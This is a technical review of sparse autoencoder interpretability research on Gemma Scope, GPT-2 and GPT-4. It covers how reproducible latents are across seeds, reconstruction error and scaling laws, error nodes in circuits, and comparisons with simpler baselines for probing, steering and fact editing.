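In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs that agree with each other are more likely to be right. They used artificial data in 16 settings, which varied the number of features and how unequal their frequencies were. Designs whose runs agreed on the latents' directions also tended to recover the true directions, with a correlation of 0.90. The correlation between agreement and recovery was 0.99 for the latents' activations.

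The paper's own method drops the encoder and solves for the best activations separately on each token, which takes more computation. On real vision and language models, it improved agreement between runs by 17.6% for directions and 35.9% for activations, compared with the average of six SAE designs.

The correlation is encouraging, but SAEs can also agree because they share the same flaw. All runs minimize the same loss, so if absorption or the merging of correlated concepts lowers that loss, every run will tend towards it. In the table of designs, TopK latents were more reproducible at an L0 of 32 than at 64, yet Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that a low L0 makes SAEs mix concepts together. A user who chose an SAE only for its reproducibility could therefore get one that is too sparse.

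### Using the seed copies in Gemma Scope 2

Gemma Scope 2 includes some SAEs from the four-layer sweep that were retrained with different seeds, along with similar copies of transcoders, crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders. Within each group, McDougall and colleagues provide these copies for only one combination of width and L0. They don't state the combination or the number of seeds in their paper, so users have to check the file list.

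Suppose copies exist for the SAE that contains latent 11025, the one at layer 53 of the Gemma 3 27B chat model whose explanation is "public model availability". We could check whether it recurs as follows:

1. Confirm that the copy has the same language model, layer, site, width and target L0.
2. Scale all decoder directions to length 1, and compute the cosine similarity between latent 11025 and every latent in the copy. Keep the most similar one.
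3. Repeat this with the encoder directions and check that the same latent comes out on top.
4. Search in the other direction, from the copy back to the original SAE. If the best match is a different latent, two latents in one SAE may correspond to one in the other.
5. Run both SAEs on the same texts and compare where the two latents are active.

We can check a single latent by picking the latent most similar to it, without running the Hungarian algorithm. Both seed studies found that this gave nearly the same results as one-to-one pairing.

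A similarity of 0.7 is far above chance, since the most similar of 262,144 random directions in a 2,304-dimensional space would have a similarity of only about 0.1. But a threshold of 0.7 still allows loose matches. A latent whose direction was an equal mix of "France" and "wine" would have a similarity of 0.71 with a pure "France" latent, so the two would count as the same latent. Reporting the actual similarity is better, and step 5 helps catch such mixtures.

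If no single latent in the copy matches latent 11025, several together may cover its direction. We can look for the five latents whose weighted sum comes closest to that direction. We use only a few because a whole dictionary can rebuild any direction. Five well-chosen latents would rebuild only a few percent of a random direction, so if they rebuild most of this one, the copy probably has the same information, divided differently among its latents.

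With only a few copies, the results are rough. A latent that recurs in half of all runs has a one in eight chance of being absent from three copies, and one that recurs in a fifth of runs has a one in five chance of appearing in a single copy. The results also may not carry over to other settings. If the copies have 65,536 latents and our finding comes from an SAE with a million, Paulo and Belrose's results suggest that the wider SAE is less reproducible, but we can't tell from them whether our latent would recur.

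Other comparisons within Google's suites are less independent than they seem. A match between a chat SAE in Gemma Scope 2 and its base SAE doesn't count as an independent replication. According to Paulo and Belrose, the Google DeepMind team told them that every SAE in the first Gemma Scope suite used the same seed, so SAEs of the same width at neighbouring layers, or at different L0 values, may have similar latents partly because they had the same starting weights. Finding a latent at two sparsity levels in that suite shows that it survives a change in L0, but not that it would survive a change of seed.

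### Noise or a feature that one run happened to find

A latent that doesn't recur in another SAE may still look interpretable. Paulo and Belrose found one that responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation predicted its activations with a score of 0.87 out of 1, but the latent paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. Latents without a match had worse explanations on average, but many scored well. Paulo and Belrose conclude that any single SAE misses some interpretable latents.

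A good explanation of a latent doesn't show that the model has learned a feature. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Few of the latents were stable, but their explanations could still score highly. This is possible because even a random network passes on information about which word it received, and an SAE can find patterns in that information.

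Unstable latents also appear to matter little individually. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable latents from the reconstruction affected explained variance and the model's loss much less than removing stable ones, even though they removed four times as many unstable latents to compensate for their lower activity. Unstable latents tended to respond to the spelling of words, such as those starting with "Tor". The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their explanations, compared with 11% for stable latents, so users can treat an explanation that mentions substrings as a warning sign.

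We would expect a latent for any rare concept to have a small average effect. A latent for an obscure chemical hardly changes the loss on ordinary text, even if the model depends on it in the few passages where the chemical appears. To judge such a latent, we need to test it on those passages.

Another experiment suggests that unstable latents help to reconstruct a model's activations and aren't just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from many SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from the 16,384 that recurred most often. After brief training, it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE, but during that training some of its latents moved towards directions that recur less often. Suite makers could use the same method to release more reproducible dictionaries, but they would have to train several SAEs for each one they publish.

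Many unrepeated latents most likely describe something real in the model, but with arbitrary boundaries. To test whether a latent's direction is special, we can remove it from the model's activations on relevant texts, measure the effect on the output, and repeat the test with other directions from the same small group of dimensions. If only the latent's own direction has a specific effect, the model probably uses it as a unit, and one run happened to find it. If neighbouring directions have a similar effect, the evidence supports a claim about the group of dimensions but not about the latent.

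## Measuring what the reconstruction leaves out

An SAE's reconstruction error is the part of an activation that its latents fail to rebuild. That part could include a concept that no latent in the suite represents. Suite makers publish the size of the error as an average over a large sample of text, so users can learn very little from it about any one concept.

### How an average hides a missing concept

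Suppose an SAE's squared error averages 10 on activations with a variance of 100, so its fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 0.10. The SAE has no latent for a legal doctrine that comes up on one token in 10,000. On those tokens, the missing concept adds 10 to the squared error.

| | Average squared error | FVU |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens, if the SAE had the latent | 10 | 0.10 |
| All tokens, without the latent | 10.001 | 0.10001 |
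| Only tokens about the doctrine, without the latent | 20 | 0.20 |

A published evaluation wouldn't show the difference between the first two rows, even if it reported delta loss. If the gap raised the model's loss by 2 on each of those tokens, enough to cut the probability of the right word from 0.8 to 0.11, the average delta loss would rise by only 0.0002. To find the gap, we have to measure the error on texts about the doctrine and compare it with the error on similar legal texts that don't mention the doctrine. SAEs generally reconstruct unfamiliar kinds of text badly, so without this comparison we couldn't tell whether the error came from the gap.

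The same FVU can also harm the model more at one site than at another. Suppose the residual stream at some layer has a variance of 100 and the MLP's output has a variance of 4. At an FVU of 0.1, an SAE on the stream introduces a squared error of 10, while one on the MLP output adds an error of only 0.4 to the stream that later layers read, which is 25 times smaller. Lieberum and colleagues suggest this is why Gemma Scope's residual-stream SAEs have a higher delta loss. They add that replacing the whole stream with its mean also hurts the model far more than replacing one sublayer's output with its mean.

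### One SAE, two verdicts

A score that uses ablation as its baseline can make a large drop in performance look small. Gao and colleagues report that their 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4 scores 98.2% against a baseline that sets the activations to zero, but that GPT-4 with the SAE inserted has the same loss as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

An SAE can score 98.2% and still raise the model's loss to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute, because an increase in loss that is small compared with the effect of zeroing the residual stream can be large compared with the gains from more training. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2.00, and zeroing the stream raises it to 12.00. A score of 98.2% means that the SAE causes only 1.8% of this increase of 10, so the loss with the SAE is 2.18. A developer can convert that loss into compute using the trend across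 its own language models. If each tenfold increase in training compute lowers their loss by 0.18 in this range, a loss of 2.18 corresponds to a tenth of the intact model's compute.

Gao and colleagues prefer the compute measure for this reason, but it has limits too. A model trained with a tenth of the compute would probably be somewhat worse at most things, whereas inserting the SAE might barely affect performance on ordinary text and mainly reduce it on a few difficult subjects. The 10% figure is also for a single SAE at one layer. Inserting SAEs at many layers would probably reduce performance more.

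Outsiders usually don't have the training curves needed for this conversion. For Gemma Scope 2, a rough substitute is to insert an SAE into the 12B model and compare the resulting loss with that of the intact 4B model on the same text. If the two losses are close, inserting the SAE raises the loss about as much as switching from the 12B model to the 4B model.

### OpenAI's scaling law

Could a wide enough dictionary remove the error? Gao and colleagues trained SAEs of many widths on GPT-4 activations and fitted a formula for the normalized error, which is the same ratio as the FVU. With $n$ latents, of which $k$ are active on each token, the fit is

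$$L(n,k) = e^{\,-0.50 \,+\, 0.26 \ln k \,-\, 0.017 \ln n \,-\, 0.042 \ln k \,\ln n} + e^{\,-1.32 \,-\, 0.085 \ln k}$$

The first term shrinks as the SAE gets wider. The second doesn't contain $n$, so no increase in width can reduce it. At $k = 32$ the formula simplifies to

$$L(n, 32) \approx 1.49\, n^{-0.163} + 0.199$$

| Latents | Term that shrinks with width | Term that doesn't | Total error |
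|---|---|---|---|
| $2^{17}$ (131,072) | 0.220 | 0.199 | 0.419 |
| $2^{24}$ (about 17 million) | 0.100 | 0.199 | 0.299 |
| $2^{31}$ (about 2 billion, extrapolated) | 0.045 | 0.199 | 0.244 |

Making the SAE 128 times wider lowers the error from 0.42 to 0.30, and the constant term accounts for two thirds of the remaining error. Widening it by another factor of 128 would lower the error by only about 0.05 more. Raising the number of active latents, $k$, from 32 to 128 helps a little by lowering the constant term from 0.20 to 0.18. The formula holds only when $k$ is far below the number of entries in the activation vector.

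The fit is good evidence that returns from width diminish for these SAEs. The researchers hadn't been sure the curve should include a constant term, and were surprised that adding one made the fit substantially better. The value of 0.20 is an extrapolation to unlimited width, so it depends on the curve continuing in the shape they chose. It also applies to only one layer of one language model. Gao and colleagues found that SAEs for larger language models need to be wider to reach the same error, and that their error falls more slowly with width.

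We can't work out from this formula how many features an SAE is missing. An SAE with an error of 0.30 explains 70% of the variance in GPT-4's activations, but it could still lack most of the rare concepts, because strong, common ones account for most of the variance. When adding latents lowers the error, some of the gain comes from splitting concepts the SAE already had, so a new latent doesn't necessarily capture a new concept. The constant term could also have several causes. Gao and colleagues mention unstructured noise in the activations, which holds nothing of interest to users, and other kinds of structure that a sparse sum of directions can't easily represent, which could hold a lot.

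### Splitting the error into two parts

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined what the error consists of. "Dark matter" is their name for the variance that SAEs leave unexplained. They used 329 SAEs from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope and about 247,000 activations, and asked how much of each SAE's error a linear formula could predict from the original activation.

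They defined the error as $e = x - \hat{x}$ and found the matrix $B$ for which $Bx$ is closest to $e$ on average. They call $Bx$ the linear error and the remainder, $e - Bx$, the nonlinear error. To avoid overfitting, they fitted $B$ on 150,000 activations and tested it on the others.

The toy SAE applied to "Paris" and "Rome" has a purely linear error. It always drops the third entry of the vector, which is 0.5 for one token and −0.5 for the other, so a formula that copies the third entry predicts the error perfectly. Any direction that an SAE leaves out altogether produces linear error. But if a latent has a threshold of 1, the SAE drops a concept with strength 0.9 and keeps one with strength 1.1. The error is 0.9 in the first case and 0 in the second, and no linear formula fits this pattern well. An SAE can therefore produce nonlinear error even when the model's features are simple directions.

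Engels and colleagues report that they could predict about half of the variance in the error vector, but the share ranged from 15% to 72% depending on the SAE. It was lower for wider SAEs and for those with a higher L0. Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10% too short, so they checked whether $B$ was only undoing this shrinkage. If it were, $Bx$ would point in almost the same direction as $x$, but the cosine similarity between the two was only around 0.5.

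They then found that as width increased, the linear error shrank at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of the 9B model, while the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant for a given L0. At the other layers they examined in detail, the nonlinear error also seemed to fall somewhat with width, though Gemma Scope has few widths there to compare. A higher L0 reduced the nonlinear error. This fits the threshold example, in which the loss comes from leaving latents inactive rather than from not having them.

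Engels and colleagues infer that features the SAE hasn't learned yet are mostly in the linear part of the error, because that part shrinks as the dictionary grows. To test this, they trained a new SAE on each part of the error from a layer 20 SAE with 16,384 latents. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part did worse, with an FVU of 0.59 compared with 0.54, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower for interpretability. These differences are in the expected direction but modest, so the split probably doesn't separate missing features cleanly from everything else.

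The nonlinear part of the error still affects the language model's performance. When Engels and colleagues added one part of the error back to the reconstruction, the model's loss improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part. When they kept the decoder but replaced the encoder with a slower search for each token's active latents, the total FVU fell by 3 to 5%, but the nonlinear error stayed almost unchanged.

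A constant nonlinear error may explain only part of the constant term in OpenAI's scaling law. For the Gemma SAEs, the total error appeared to level off above the nonlinear error, which implies that even an extremely wide SAE would leave some linear error. That linear error may include dense information, which the sparsity penalty discourages the SAE from representing. The method could help answer an open question about the frequency penalty in Gemma Scope 2: whether an SAE without dense latents drops information such as a token's position. If a linear classifier could read the position from the error but not from the reconstruction, the SAE would have dropped it.

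Narrow and wide SAEs have high reconstruction error on mostly the same tokens. A user whose texts have unusually high error at 16,384 latents therefore shouldn't expect a million latents to fix this, although the wider SAE will usually have lower error on average. McDougall and colleagues still list three questions as open: how to measure what SAEs miss, how much it matters in practice, and whether truly nonlinear features exist.

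### Do SAE errors do unusual damage?

Two errors of the same size can have very different effects on a language model. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE Reconstruction Errors Are (Empirically) Pathological*, compared SAE errors with random ones on 2 million tokens of text, using Bloom's ReLU SAEs for GPT-2 small. He replaced each activation vector either with its SAE reconstruction or with a random point at the same distance from the original.

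He measured the damage with KL divergence, which compares the model's probabilities for every possible next token before and after the change, and is zero if they are identical. Replacing the residual stream with the reconstruction caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much divergence as replacing it with the random point, depending on the layer. For SAEs on the attention output, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

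Gurnee found that shrinkage didn't explain the gap. Errors building up across a passage didn't explain it either, because the gap remained when he changed a single token. Many reconstructions were about as harmful as random points, but others were far worse, and tokens with a large gap at one layer tended to have one at other layers too. He concluded that SAEs make systematic errors, so reducing reconstruction error further might not make them more faithful to the model.

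But the random points may have been too easy a comparison. Real activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A random vector spreads its length evenly over all 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small's residual stream, so most of it lies in directions that the model may barely use. In *Interim research report*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) tried a more realistic comparison by moving an activation towards another one, but this also subtracts the original activation, which does damage of its own.

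*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) fixed this by using the difference between two unrelated activations as the direction. If activations are sums of features, this difference is a mixture of real features, and moving along it doesn't require erasing the original activation. Lee and Heimersheim reran Gurnee's experiment and confirmed his result for random points. With the new directions, the damage was generally much closer to that of the SAE's reconstruction, and at layer 6 it was nearly the same. The match varied a lot between layers, and they tested only GPT-2 small.

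This revision removes most of the reason to think SAE errors are peculiar. They still do about as much damage as a mixture of real features of the same size, which is what we would expect if they contain information the model uses, so users can't treat them as background noise.

Some evidence also suggests that a list of active latents does not fully describe an activation. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations Composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations out of SAE latents. Real activations sit on a plateau, where small changes have little effect on GPT-2's output, but the artificial ones did not show the same plateau. Choosing latents with realistic statistics and geometry made the artificial activations more similar to real ones but did not produce this plateau.

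### Error nodes in circuit analysis

Because latents don't rebuild the activations exactly, a circuit graph made only of latents would describe a slightly different model. Researchers therefore add an error node at each site, which holds whatever the SAE missed there:

$$x = \hat{x} + e$$

The graph reproduces the model exactly when it includes every latent and error node, regardless of how good the SAEs are, so a perfect match is no evidence that the latents explain anything. Each latent comes with texts that activate it and perhaps an explanation, but an error node is a vector with neither.

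*What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a write-up of preliminary results from an AI Safety Camp project, examines these nodes in Gemma 2 2B with Gemma Scope. The task was to choose the right verb form after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the verb must agree with "girls". The team scored circuits by faithfulness:

$$F = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

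$m$ is how strongly the model favors the right verb form over the wrong one. The team computed $m(\text{circuit})$ by replacing every node outside the circuit with its average value over the dataset, and $m(\text{nothing})$ by replacing every node in this way. A circuit that performs as well as the full model scores 1.

The average was again misleading for one circuit of about 1,000 nodes. Its average faithfulness was 0.83, but this was inflated by extreme scores on prompts where the model did not clearly favor an answer. On the roughly 16,000 prompts where the model clearly favored the right answer, the average was 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half of these prompts and failed almost completely on the rest.

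When the team then removed the residual-stream error nodes at the last token in all but the final two layers, faithfulness fell to 0.13. Removing the attention and MLP error nodes reduced it much less, as we would expect from the difference between sites. The residual-stream errors therefore carried something the model needed for this task, even though subject-verb agreement is so common that we might expect the SAEs to have latents for everything involved.

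Next, they kept the errors removed but reset some later latents to their values in the intact model. Restoring the 25 most important latents at layer 18 raised faithfulness to about 0.6, and including layer 19 raised it to 0.8–0.9. Restoring as few as three latents from layers 16 to 21 recovered all of the faithfulness. The errors apparently matter mainly because the model uses them to compute a small group of later latents.

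The team's preferred explanation is cross-layer superposition, where several layers each add part of a feature. The SAEs would then detect the feature only after the last of those layers has added its part. The errors could also contain ordinary features that the SAEs at those layers missed. The restoration experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the restored values came from the intact model and so already included the errors' effects.

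In the published circuit that the team started from, the most important latent up to layer 18 responds to plural subjects, and the error node at layer 17 has a strong direct influence on it. We could reasonably claim that the model represents a plural subject at layer 18 and uses that representation to choose the verb, but not that we know how the model worked out that the subject was plural, because part of that computation passes through the error node, which nobody can interpret.

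An error node's influence on the answer matters more here than its size, because a large error can be irrelevant to the question and a small one can be decisive. If error nodes carry 40% of the influence on an answer, the latents account for at most 60%, and the remaining 40% could come from the same mechanism or a different one. A paper that presents a circuit should therefore report this share and how well the circuit performs when its error nodes are removed. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* reports that error nodes also carry a considerable share of the influence in Anthropic's attribution graphs, especially on complex or unusual prompts.

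Engels and colleagues found that the outputs of SAEs at neighbouring sites could predict up to about 10% of the error in a residual-stream SAE. Using those outputs might make some error nodes slightly smaller, but most of each one would remain unexplained.

### End-to-end fine-tuning

Ordinary SAE training reduces the squared error, whether or not the model uses the part of the activation that the SAE gets wrong. End-to-end training also penalizes changes in the model's predictions. McDougall and colleagues applied it to "a select few" finished SAEs and transcoders in Gemma Scope 2, as a short extra phase with the loss

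$$\text{loss} = \frac{\text{MSE} + \alpha\beta\,\text{KL}}{1 + \beta}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{KL} + 10^{-8}}$$

MSE is the reconstruction error, and KL is the divergence between the model's predictions with and without the SAE. The developers choose $\beta$, and setting it to 0 results in ordinary training on the reconstruction error.

The factor $\alpha$ puts the MSE and the KL on the same scale. If the MSE is 0.2 and the KL is 0.05, $\alpha$ is 4, and each term contributes 0.2. Training treats $\alpha$ as a constant when it computes the gradient, so with $\beta = 1$, reducing the KL by 1% counts as much as reducing the MSE by 1%. With $\beta = 3$, it counts three times as much. The makers can therefore use the same $\beta$ at different layers and widths, even where the raw sizes of the two errors differ greatly.

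An SAE trained this way should have a lower delta loss than its FVU would suggest, because it can make larger errors in directions the model ignores. This makes it a better choice for inserting into a model that has to keep working, but its latents aren't necessarily better. Lee and Heimersheim compared latents from ordinary and end-to-end SAEs with an L0 of about 30 at layer 6 of GPT-2 small. Adding the directions of end-to-end latents to an activation changed the model's output no more than adding those of ordinary latents, and latents from the purest end-to-end design had the least effect. They warn that comparing SAEs at equal L0 may not be fair, because end-to-end SAEs preserve more of the model's performance at a given L0.

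An end-to-end SAE can also reproduce the model's predictions while making later layers process the reconstruction differently from the original activation. The Gemma Scope 2 loss limits this risk by keeping the reconstruction term. But McDougall and colleagues don't report separate results for the fine-tuned SAEs, so users would have to measure the effect themselves. They would also need to check whether an SAE is one of the few fine-tuned ones before comparing its delta loss with that of a neighbouring layer.

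Fine-tuning doesn't remove the problem of averages, because the KL is itself a mean over the training text. A concept that appears on one token in 10,000 has little influence on that mean unless missing the concept changes the model's predictions drastically. Someone studying a legal doctrine would still need to insert the SAE, run the model on texts about the doctrine, and check whether its answers change.

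## Comparing latents with simpler baselines

Another way to judge an SAE is to test whether it does better than a simpler method on a practical task. In most published comparisons of this kind, SAEs have not done better. Each comparison used particular SAEs from a released suite, though, so a different layer, width or L0 might have changed the result.

### Probing on 113 datasets

An SAE probe is a linear probe that takes latents as input instead of the raw activation vector. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) expected SAE probes to have an advantage when examples were few or badly labelled, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful latents should be less likely to fit accidental patterns. Two of the five researchers had helped build Gemma Scope.

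They collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. Most of the work used Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, where ordinary probes did best. They built each SAE probe as follows:

1. Run the model on every text and record the activation vector on the last token.
2. Pass the vectors through the SAE and compute, for each latent, the difference between its average activation on "yes" texts and on "no" texts.
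3. Keep the 16 or 128 latents with the largest differences.
4. Fit a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, to those latents.

The baselines were logistic regression on the raw activation vector and four other common classifiers. A researcher who tries many SAE probes will often find one that beats the baseline on a test set by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore simulated a researcher who picks whichever method does best on separate validation data and only then measures its test score. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without.

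With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe scored best on validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes to the available methods slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes brought no average improvement with as few as two training examples, or when only 5% of examples were positive. They also did no better than logistic regression when the researchers flipped up to half of the labels.

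The main result doesn't seem to depend on an unlucky choice of SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues first tried every Gemma Scope SAE at that layer and found that width hardly mattered but a higher L0 gave better probes. They then used the SAEs with the highest available L0 at widths of 16,384, 131,072 and about a million. They got the same result with a Llama Scope SAE at layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B, which had 128K latents and an L0 of 55. They also compared eight SAE designs from SAEBench, all with 16,384 latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The newer designs scored slightly higher, but the trend was not statistically significant.

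Another of their findings could easily be specific to the suite. Latent 122774, in an SAE with 131,072 latents and an L0 of 114, detects the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. When they translated the test texts into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64, and the latent didn't activate on the French phrase at all. SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression on changed texts like these. But the researchers ran this test with a single wide SAE, trained mostly on English, because Neuronpedia had descriptions of its latents. A narrower SAE or one trained on multilingual text might do better.

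A weak baseline can also make SAEs look better than they are. Researchers at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's highest activation anywhere in a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets, the share on which SAE probes beat the baseline rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when they gave the baseline access to the whole text too, using a probe that learns which tokens to weight most heavily.

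### Detecting harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a narrower test of whether probes could detect harmful intent in messages to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, even when a jailbreak disguised it. They trained the probes on some jailbreaks and tested them on others. They included harmless requests that contain harmful text, such as asking the model to repeat a passage in capital letters. The training set had 4,046 prompts, and the test set of unfamiliar prompts had 3,850.

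A linear probe at layer 20 scored an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Single latents from Gemma Scope did much worse and couldn't fit the training set. About 20 latents together could fit it and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. The researchers had expected the opposite, since a probe built from a few real concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental features of the training prompts.

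The team suspected that probes on the chat SAEs' latents fell short of the linear probe because the SAEs' training data lacked real conversations. They trained new SAEs entirely on conversations and also fine-tuned the existing ones on conversations. Both helped about equally, and fine-tuning closed about half of the gap to the linear probe. Replacing some latents with freshly initialized ones before fine-tuning made no clear difference to the probes, and neither did adding the probe's own prompts to the SAE's training data.

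The reconstruction error contained some of the missing information. A linear probe trained on the reconstruction scored about 0.002 lower than one trained on the original activations on familiar prompts, and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. With the fine-tuned SAEs, the gap on unfamiliar prompts was 0.039. Anyone who tested only familiar prompts would have concluded that the SAE kept nearly all the information relevant to harmful intent.

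The training data therefore explains part of the failure, but the cause of the rest is less clear. Smith and colleagues suggest that the SAEs may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them. Harmful intent may also not be a simple concept in the model, because the labels depend partly on the values of the people who wrote them.

A commenter on the report argued that if the model has a feature of its own that agrees with the human labels on 98% of prompts, an SAE could learn that feature perfectly and still lose to a linear probe, which learns directly from the labels. The probe would still be the better safety filter, but the SAE might better show how the model sorts requests. The commenter proposed predicting whether the model will refuse, which would test the SAE against the model's behaviour instead of a human category.

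### Steering with Gemma Scope in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with about a dozen other methods at detecting a concept in a text and at steering a chat model to include the concept in its answers. The concepts came from Neuronpedia's descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, with 500 for each of four sites: the residual stream at layers 10 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B and at layers 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Methods that need labelled data got 144 examples per concept.

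For steering, a language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The final score is their harmonic mean, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. If any rating is 0, the final score is also 0, so an answer gets no credit for only repeating the concept's name.

The simplest supervised method in the comparison, difference in means, subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns one direction that is meant to work for both tasks. These are some of the averages over the four sites:

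| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

Most of the SAE's deficit in detection disappeared when Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to choose the latent. The dictionary often had a suitable latent, but it wasn't the one whose description named the concept. They acknowledge that the descriptions focus too much on individual words and that this partly explains the poor SAE results. Even with the latent chosen this way, the SAE's score of 0.917 is barely better than that of counting words, which doesn't use the model's activations.

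As in the entity study, better detection didn't always mean more influence on the model. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE.

Wu and colleagues had to use base-model SAEs on the 2B chat model, which was not ideal. This mismatch probably wasn't the main reason for the low steering scores, because scores were about as low on the 9B model, which has its own chat SAEs. They don't give the SAEs' L0 in the main text, which anyone repeating the test with another suite would need to match.

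### Choosing latents by their effect on outputs

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argues that *AxBench* mostly tested the wrong latents. It distinguishes latents that respond to patterns in the input from latents that promote particular words in the output. Latent 9508 at layer 8 is of the first kind and is active on the word "primary". Steering strongly with it made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". Steering with latent 8827 at layer 22, which is of the second kind, made the model write about hair, and the sentences were fluent when the strength was right.

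To tell the two kinds apart, they gave each latent an output score:

1. Multiply the latent's decoder direction by the matrix that turns the model's final vector into word scores, and list the 20 words it promotes most.
2. Run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," with the latent strongly amplified.
3. Take the highest-ranked of the 20 words and compute

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

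Here $r$ is the word's rank among all possible next words, $|V|$ is the number of possible words and $p$ is the word's probability. The output score is the increase in $P$ compared with the unmodified model. If a word's probability rises from almost zero to 0.8, the latent's score is about 0.8.

Using Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,384 latents, Arad and colleagues scored 100 random latents at each layer of the 2B and 9B models. Output scores were near zero in the first half of each network and much higher in the last third. They then repeated the AxBench steering test on the 9B chat model:

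| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, reported in *AxBench* | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, reported in *AxBench* | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting, reported in *AxBench* | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The filter clearly picks out latents that steer better, but the table overstates how far SAEs have caught up. At layer 31, about three quarters of the improvement came from rerunning the test without the filter. Arad and colleagues suggest that their sample of instructions or an unstable judge may be responsible. They took the other methods' scores from *AxBench*, so we don't know whether those would also have improved in a new run.

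The filter also removes the concepts whose latents score badly. The SAE average therefore covers only the remaining concepts, while the averages for prompting and ReFT-r1 cover every concept. The higher score doesn't help a user who needs to steer towards a discarded concept. A fair comparison would rerun every method on the remaining concepts.

Filtering by output score might also discard useful latents. Ferrando and colleagues changed whether a model refused by using a latent that affects how later attention heads process a name. On a prompt without a name, such a latent might barely change the next word.

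In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used a supervised method to select and label latents, and came close to the AxBench score of LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning. They also found that a low L0 may not be necessary for good steering. LoRA itself, though, scored only about 0.6 on the 9B model, well below prompting. If users need labelled data to choose a latent, they could use the same data to compute a steering direction without an SAE.

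*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour are not the best set for steering. Latents with directions similar to a linear probe's tended to steer about equally well, which suggests using several split latents together.

*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) combines 100 Gemma Scope latents at layer 20 or 31 of the 9B chat model and reports higher scores than prompting in five of seven versions of its task. The published figures are the best of 34 results across 17 steering strengths and two other settings, so some of that lead could come from this selection.

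Together, these studies show that the very low SAE scores in *AxBench* came partly from how Wu and colleagues chose the latents. They don't show that steering with the first match from a Neuronpedia search for a concept works better than a well-written prompt.

### Separating a city's country from its continent

Editing a fact inside a model is a stricter test than steering, because the edit should leave related facts unchanged. In *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) tested whether SAE latents represent a city's country separately from its continent. They used OpenAI's TopK SAEs, Bloom's ReLU SAEs and two kinds of end-to-end SAE from Apollo Research.

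For each SAE, they learned from examples which latents to treat as "country" latents. They then ran GPT-2 small on "Paris" but set those latents to the values they have for "Tokyo". If the latents encode only the country, the model should now place Paris in Japan but still in Europe. The score is the average of the accuracies for changing the country and keeping the continent. Leaving the latents unchanged would score about 50, because it keeps every continent and changes hardly any countries.

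They ran the same test on individual neurons (single entries of the residual stream) and on directions learned specifically for this task by a supervised method, distributed alignment search (DAS).

| Units edited | Layer 1 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 94 | 94 |
| Neurons | 71 | 73 |
| OpenAI's SAE latents | 73 | 70 |
| Bloom's SAE latents | 43 | 64 |
| Apollo's SAE latents | 54 and 59 | 44 and 44 |

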